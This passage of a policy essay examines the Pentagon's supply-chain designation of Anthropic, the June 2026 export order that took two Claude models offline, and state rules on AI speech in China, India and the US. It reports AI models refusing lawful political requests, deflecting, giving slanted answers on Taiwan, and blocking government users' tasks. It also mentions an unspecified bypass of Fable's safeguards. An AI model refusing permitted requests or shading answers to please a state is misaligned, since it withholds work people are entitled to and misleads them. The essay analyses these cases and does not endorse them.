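### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. He relied on two statutes, which send legal challenges to different courts:

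| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What officials must do first | Consult colleagues, make a written finding and tell Congress | Make a written finding and let the supplier respond, unless the need is urgent |
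| Where the company can sue | Ordinary federal trial courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result by December 2026 | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, with a request for rehearing pending |

Under both laws, the secretary must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that a globalised computer industry had exposed military systems to attack. Two years later, the department's instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Alexander wrote that officials had previously applied the label only to foreign companies such as Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer.

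The department's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Its chief negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat in a memo on 2 March. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here".

### The government's case

The department had good reasons to reject Anthropic's terms. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks listeners to imagine Elon Musk selling the armed forces access to his Starlink satellites under a Democratic president. Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides that Congress has not authorised a war. A military cannot let a contractor cut off a service its operations depend on, even under a condition that sounds reasonable. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" are broad terms too, and Anthropic wanted a say in what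 they meant.

Two incidents made the worry more concrete. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive, speaking to another contractor, questioned Claude's use in an active military operation. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander could still reasonably wonder what would happen in the next operation.

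Lin found it undisputed that once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. The department also tested each new model before using it. Anthropic could still exert control by ending the contract or by training its next model to refuse more requests.

The other part of the government's case concerns who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Ben Thompson argued that such decisions belong to Congress and the president. Gruber (2026), quoting Thompson on the blog Daring Fireball, answered that Congress had played no part in the affair. Without new legislation on AI surveillance, "all lawful uses" left the executive branch to interpret old laws for itself, as it did when it collected Americans' phone records. Alexander added that the work would be so highly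 classified that Anthropic could hardly go to court over an illegal order.

Even critics of the designation accept that all of this is a reason to find another supplier. Ball wrote, in a passage quoted on Noahpinion, that the military should probably not agree to terms like Anthropic's and that companies should probably not try to set them. He thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why.

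The department had a reason to do more than cancel one contract, because Claude was also part of products that other contractors sold to the military. An order to keep Claude out of all military work would have covered those products. In his announcement, Hegseth went much further and told military contractors to stop using Claude even outside their military work, such as in an aircraft parts supplier's accounts department. A speaker in a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, called the loss of business with other defence contractors the more important part of the threat.

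### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, according to AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic PBC v U.S. Department of War*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

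Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused the 2010 law. She rejected only some claims against individual agencies and the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin severely criticised the evidence. The government's only justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that "backdoors" might let Anthropic disable Claude during combat. In court, the government no longer defended that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It said instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as an admission that officials were punishing criticism. She also found no sign of what less severe measures they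 had considered. By April, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. MeriTalk reported that Lin's ruling permanently blocked the designation under the 2010 law but left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

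The appeal turned largely on the meaning of two verbs in the 2018 law. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word implied a bad motive, so it mattered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading made any contractor a security risk if it could enforce a limit that the department found unreasonable.

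Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. He also found that the department had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

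The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. It is much harder to call an American supplier "an adversary" than "any person", and harder to show that it would "subvert" a system than "manipulate" one. But the judges also disagreed about why officials had acted and whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing, even though the same Constitution applied in both courts. Lin looked closely at the officials' motives, while the majority in Washington deferred to the officials much more on national security.

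The majority's reading comes close to Patel's hypothetical. Anthropic had openly told the government about its restrictions, but the court let officials treat them as a form of manipulation because the restrictions could make Claude decline a task. The penalty was far milder than a ban, though, because the public could still use Claude.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile the department can keep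 Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

### Old powers or a new law

The dispute confirms the second premise in one respect, because officials used broad terms, written with foreign saboteurs in mind, against an American company that had refused their contract and criticised them in public. It gives less support to the larger fear about consolidating power, since Anthropic survived, one court ruled for it, and the government soon wanted to work with it again. The threat may have had more effect on other companies, which saw what could happen if they refused. Lin found that the government's actions had chilled speech.

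Neither supply-chain law nor the Defense Production Act was written for AI, and critics and defenders of regulation draw opposite lessons from that. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that if officials will stretch laws that have nothing to do with AI, nobody should give them a law aimed directly at it. He has a point about the size of the penalty, since Anthropic could lose every federal contract and still sell to the public, but a company that lost a required licence could not.

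Defenders of AI regulation reply that the government already has this discretion. The US had no AI regulator when its government threatened Anthropic with a law from the Korean War and punished it with laws from 2010 and 2018. In June, it also used export controls to take two AI models offline. Wiblin argues that the terms on which a government gets involved matter more than whether it does. The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) concludes that companies with principles need governance frameworks so they do not have to stand alone.

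A precise law could narrow some of the five decisions by defining the danger tightly, requiring published evidence and limiting the penalty. Legislators have less control over whom officials target and when, because an official can favour a company by leaving it alone. Regulating conduct instead of models, as Ball advises, would not be enough either. The 2018 law already concerns conduct, namely sabotaging or manipulating a product, and two judges still found it broad enough to cover Anthropic.

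A new law would also have to narrow the existing ones. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and although he lost under one, the other was enough to keep Claude out of the department. If Congress passed a careful AI law but left those statutes unchanged, a future secretary could ignore the new law and use whichever power had the loosest wording.

Alexander would repeal the supply-chain law, even though it is useful against companies such as Huawei. Congress has considered a narrower change. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a LessWrong post from July, the next defence bill contained language to stop officials from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms. If that language applied to both statutes, it would prohibit what Hegseth threatened to do in February. An official could still cite another reason, and a court would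 have to decide whether to believe it.

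## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

The supply-chain designation left the public free to use Claude. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department applied an export law to Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping a frontier model. The Commerce Department acted ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory permission system.

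### The voluntary testing programme

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack and perform other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

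Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only the testing programme and does not reduce officials' existing powers under other laws. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that Trump could not have created compulsory licensing without a statute anyway.

On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but saw a danger in its secret benchmarks. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout warned that the voluntary review could become de facto gatekeeping and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

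The public still knows little about the programme. On 4 August, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft framework, which the White House had no plans to publish, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework would exempt cheaper "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

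The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Officials soon handed over 132 pages. Almost everything was blacked out except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

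### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Freifeld reported that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the company had tested Fable with the government before the release and received its approval.

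On 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and that this could let a user get help with a cybersecurity task the model should have refused. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

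The two sides describe the next day differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without specifying the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a private notice that it now needed an export licence for the two models. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

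The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or employed by Anthropic. It did not forbid Americans to use them. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

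But an AI company does not usually know its users' nationality. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. Officials therefore took a product away from millions of Americans under a law on foreign trade, without having to show that any American had misused it. The restriction on staff may also have been counterproductive. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

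### How the models came back

Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, but left Fable offline. He allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, and more than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, and he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

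Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company published four commitments alongside the announcement:

- to give designated officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
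- to tell the government quickly about serious ways around the safeguards and about patterns of misuse;
- to set up teams and supply computing power for joint security research;
- to work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard.

Some of this continued testing work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. Neither side has said whether the commitments were a condition of lifting the order, and Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. In his announcement, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", even though the executive order did not require any company to get approval.

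### The export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export civilian products and technology that also have military uses. The department usually does so through published rules that apply to every exporter. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which binds one company immediately and requires no prior public consultation.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and that public restrictions have often followed. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because publication could warn the buyer and reveal how officials learned of the sale. It made less sense for the letter to Anthropic, which covered every foreigner in the world, so there was no particular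 buyer to catch off guard. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), observed that the letter appeared to be the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers someone needs to run their own copy. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for users in every country, including US allies.

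The most disputed step was treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but not the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that advice was still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

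The government could argue that access might give away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that this was enough to make access an export. With effort, people can also recover source code from a finished program, but the rules on deemed exports cover only the source code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought that particular dangerous answers might count as controlled technology. That theory would justify a control on those answers much better than it would justify a ban on all foreign use.

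No court settled the question before the order ended. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to strike down. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. A company losing customers every day may also prefer to settle, even if it expects to win.

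### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

The US government has restricted software exports before, with some of the same side effects. For much of the 1990s it required a licence to export strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies.

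Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Americans had to show they were entitled to the strong version, and many settled for the weak one because it was less trouble. A rule about foreigners left Americans less secure, for much the same reason Fable's American users lost access.

The government also traded permission for cooperation. From the end of 1996, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials with legal authority to unlock messages. Anthropic's commitments are much less intrusive, since they concern safety tests and don't include reading customers' messages. But in both periods, a company that needed permission had a strong reason to offer officials something no statute required.

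Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and authors had no adequate way to appeal to a court. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in January 2000, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

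Bernstein's case only partly helps Anthropic. He wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic sells a service and keeps its code secret, so a court might see less speech at stake. The panel's objection to unlimited discretion applies better to the June letter, which did not explain what Anthropic would have to do to bring its models back online.

Encryption was also harder to contain than Fable. Once an encryption program was on the internet, people could copy it anywhere, and the controls became steadily harder to enforce. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. A model that runs on one company's servers has such a chokepoint, so the government needed only a letter to take Fable offline.

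### Why the government acted

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a serious weakness, and that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so officials reluctantly imposed the control. Officials reportedly told Amodei that the NSA had verified the weakness (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026). Anthropic had described its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release, so officials had good reason to worry about any way around Fable's safeguards.

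Anthropic denies that the weakness was serious. A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the findings it had reviewed were minor. It later reported that several less capable models, including some from its competitors, could produce the same results. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was disproportionate. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders with the report could check its claim about other models, and the government has not published evidence against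 that claim.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was still fighting the Department of War in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, although Sacks had earlier compared GPT-5.5 to the previous version of Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely.

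Other facts fit badly with a plan to destroy the company. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic before June, and it lifted the order after 18 days. On 26 June OpenAI also limited its newest model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI is not known as an opponent of the administration, so officials were clearly worried about more than one company. However, they sent OpenAI a request before it released its model, whereas they sent Anthropic an order after release and threatened prosecution.

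Improvisation explains more of the record than either security or politics alone. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), sources said the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and had hastily used a blunt instrument. Officials complained in the same article that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, but the testing programme was voluntary and the agencies had until August to design it. One person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that Anthropic could resolve the matter by changing its attitude if perfect safeguards were impossible.

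Ball gave a similar explanation in *Leviathan Waking*, published on Hyperdimensional. Officials had to judge how serious a technical flaw was with little time, little expertise and prejudices about the company. On this account, both the security concern and the hostility were real, and no law required officials to keep them separate. If so, haste and a bad relationship with a company can lead officials to misuse power over AI, even if none of them wants to be a dictator.

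### Permission without a licensing law

When Trump signed the executive order, Ball called it a de facto licensing regime. Under de facto licensing, no law requires companies to get permission, but they cannot safely act without it. After the shutdown, Ball wrote that every leading developer should understand that "you do need an explicit green light from the government now". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the limits on OpenAI's model as further confirmation.

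An administration official more or less agreed, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration first. The economist Tyler Cowen calls this kind of informal control regulation "off the books". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the finished testing framework "voluntary" in name only.

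An informal approval protects a company less than a licence does. Anthropic believed it had the government's approval to release Fable, and it lost access to its own product three days later. A company with a formal licence can show it to a judge and demand the reasons for revoking it. A commenter on Ball's post doubted that waiting for the new programme would have helped, because officials could approve a model and still act against its developer when somebody found a partial way around its safeguards.

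The order also drew criticism from people who reject Anthropic's views on regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street found the dispute unsurprising given the company's campaign for stricter rules, but wrote that even Anthropic's opponents should see the intervention as "nothing to celebrate", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They expect unexplained export controls to make every company delay new models, and they compared the threat to a "Sword of Damocles" over each laboratory. Anthropic wants a statute with a fair and transparent process, while these critics want officials to have less power altogether, but both object to letting an official stop a product without publishing a standard.

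Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks, among other things, who decides whether a model may return and whether the department tested all models against the same standard. Several important facts are still missing from the public record:

- the technical assessment behind the order, including the NSA's reported verification;
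- the level of ability or risk at which officials will act against a model;
- the foreign military use that the letter was supposed to prevent;
- the reason officials judged the risk acceptable on 30 June;
- the text of the testing framework.

The members of Congress also asked whether other AI developers had received similar letters. Because the department sends these letters privately, outsiders can learn of one only if the company, an official or a journalist reveals it.

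## Government rules on what AI systems may say

The June order took two models away from everyone, and users noticed within hours. They would be much less likely to notice if officials changed a model's answers instead. The argument's third premise is that whoever controls AI models also controls the answers people get from them.

A safety rule can become a restriction on opinion in a few ordinary steps. A legislature forbids AI systems to produce harmful output, and a regulator decides what counts as harmful. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such output and often add filters that check questions and answers. If a developer faces a penalty for allowing prohibited output but none for blocking permitted output, it has a reason to block more than the rule requires. Millions of users then receive refusals or altered answers, and few of them ever see the rule.

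*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains how government rules on what AI models may say differ from censorship of social media. Researchers can detect and count the posts a platform deletes, but only the person who asked sees a model's refusal. Rules on models also affect ordinary work such as drafting, translating and organising, which platform moderators never controlled.

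### China's approval system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity or social stability. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt companies and researchers that don't offer such a service, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's English translation.

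Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before release. Officials call this "filing". *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes it as government approval. It works as licensing, since a provider cannot lawfully launch a service without it.

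A technical standard turns the broad terms into a test. It lists 29 types of unlawful or unhealthy content and calls for providers to submit an assessment when they file, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so to pass, a model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

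The Measures are still in force and labeled "interim". By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing process, according to Digital Policy Alert. China's legislature included AI legislation in its 2026 work plan, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports no official draft. New rules for companion chatbots require a safety assessment before launch and another when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

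The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the rules by auditing models' answers to politically sensitive questions, and it can fine companies or shut them down. A company can in principle challenge a penalty in court, but the Communist Party controls the courts.

### What Chinese models refuse to say

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, human-rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages, and asked each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

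About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The refusals could also have causes other than regulation. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of political writing from the Chinese internet, so a model might have had less to learn from. However, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models differed more from other models than each model's answers differed between Chinese and English. The gap between Chinese and other models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Measures took effect, but its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the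 rules caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues made a tighter comparison. They asked Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, in English, for help with lawful and peaceful political activity, and changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions of each request. The models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but would not do the same for Chinese cities.

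The models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise. Even when the user supported the government, they refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise others, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests to express an opinion. Researchers had earlier found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could spur people to act together.

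The models allowed less criticism than those censors did. They refused 42 per cent of requests for government criticism that involved no organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests rather than fulfil them, three of the four correctly identified them as involving no organising about 95 per cent of the time. So these models could usually make the distinction, but their training or filters blocked the criticism anyway. This is consistent with developers restricting more than they must because they fear a penalty, although general safety training or slanted training data could also have contributed.

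In Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models avoided more questions without openly refusing. They deflected 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English.

A provider can also block a request before it reaches the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked 19 models to write about claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Moonshot used a filter to block 55 of the 200 requests to its model Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of those critical of China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied slightly more often when the claims were critical of China.

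Most people who use these models will rarely see a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's overall refusal rate was under 3 per cent between July and September 2025, with refusals concentrated on subjects such as the persecution of intellectuals.

A slanted answer is harder to spot than a refusal. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan. All six Chinese models failed, and two scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. One of the two, DeepSeek R1, wrote in its reasoning that it must accurately convey the "One China principle". *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which studies models that read images, warns that censorship can take the form of a fluent, on-topic answer. China's limit on refusals may encourage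 this, because a model that cannot decline a question must give an answer the regulator will accept.

### Political influence without an AI rule

American models show a milder version of the same pattern, although no US law requires it. Liu and colleagues found that four of them refused 22.9 per cent of political requests about China and none of the otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy.

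The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten countries or territories. The models refused 34 per cent of these requests when the target was in a place that punishes criticism of its rulers, such as Saudi Arabia or Thailand, and 14 per cent elsewhere. The requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, where none of those laws applied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king.

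Models differed widely in which requests they refused. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. Developers can therefore avoid such refusals. The Oversight Board could not tell whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused them.

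Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, studied how state control of media can affect AI systems through their training data. They found 3.1 million documents in a public training collection that matched text scripted or curated by the Chinese state. After they trained an open model further on only 6,400 such documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

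These findings weaken the third premise as an argument against AI regulation, because a state that controls its press can influence foreign models without regulating their developers. But a government can influence training data only slowly and imprecisely, whereas a regulator can tell a developer which answers to change and check that it has changed them.

### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that experts had accused him of policies that some characterised as fascist. Tech Policy Press reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, called the answer a direct violation of India's rules for online platforms. He added that unreliable AI was no excuse for breaking the law, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection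 blog.

Days later, on 1 March, and weeks before a general election, the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" model. Platforms also had to ensure that their systems did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The privacy association IAPP noted that key terms, including "untested", had no uniform definition. Every language model makes mistakes, so an official could have called almost any of them unreliable.

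The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the need for permission but kept a duty to label unreliable models. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), presumed that the ministry was responding to industry concerns.

The timing strongly suggests that the dispute over Modi influenced the advisory, but the ministry had already been issuing guidance on deepfakes, so the dispute may not have been the only cause. The advisory's effect on Gemini is also unclear. On 12 March Google said it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, but it was doing the same in other countries with elections that year.

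### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It applies to the models that federal agencies buy and leaves companies free to sell any model to the public. David Sacks, then at the White House, said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

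Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

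Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these principles to their purchasing rules. A vendor must supply basic documents about its model and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for more, including:

- the hidden instructions that guide the model's answers;
- the kinds of output that its filters block;
- the results of tests for political bias;
- any changes that the developer made to comply with the rules of a US state or a foreign government.

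If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The guidance does not bind national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. Axios noted that the word "woke" appears only where the guidance cites that title, and that the text reads more like the usual terms for high-risk contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) has since told its buyers how to put the principles into their contracts. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

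There seems to be no before-and-after study of how the order affected models. Anthropic reports a score of 94 per cent on its own test of political even-handedness, but a company with customers in both parties has commercial reasons to seek balance even without the order.

| | China | India, March 2024 | United States |
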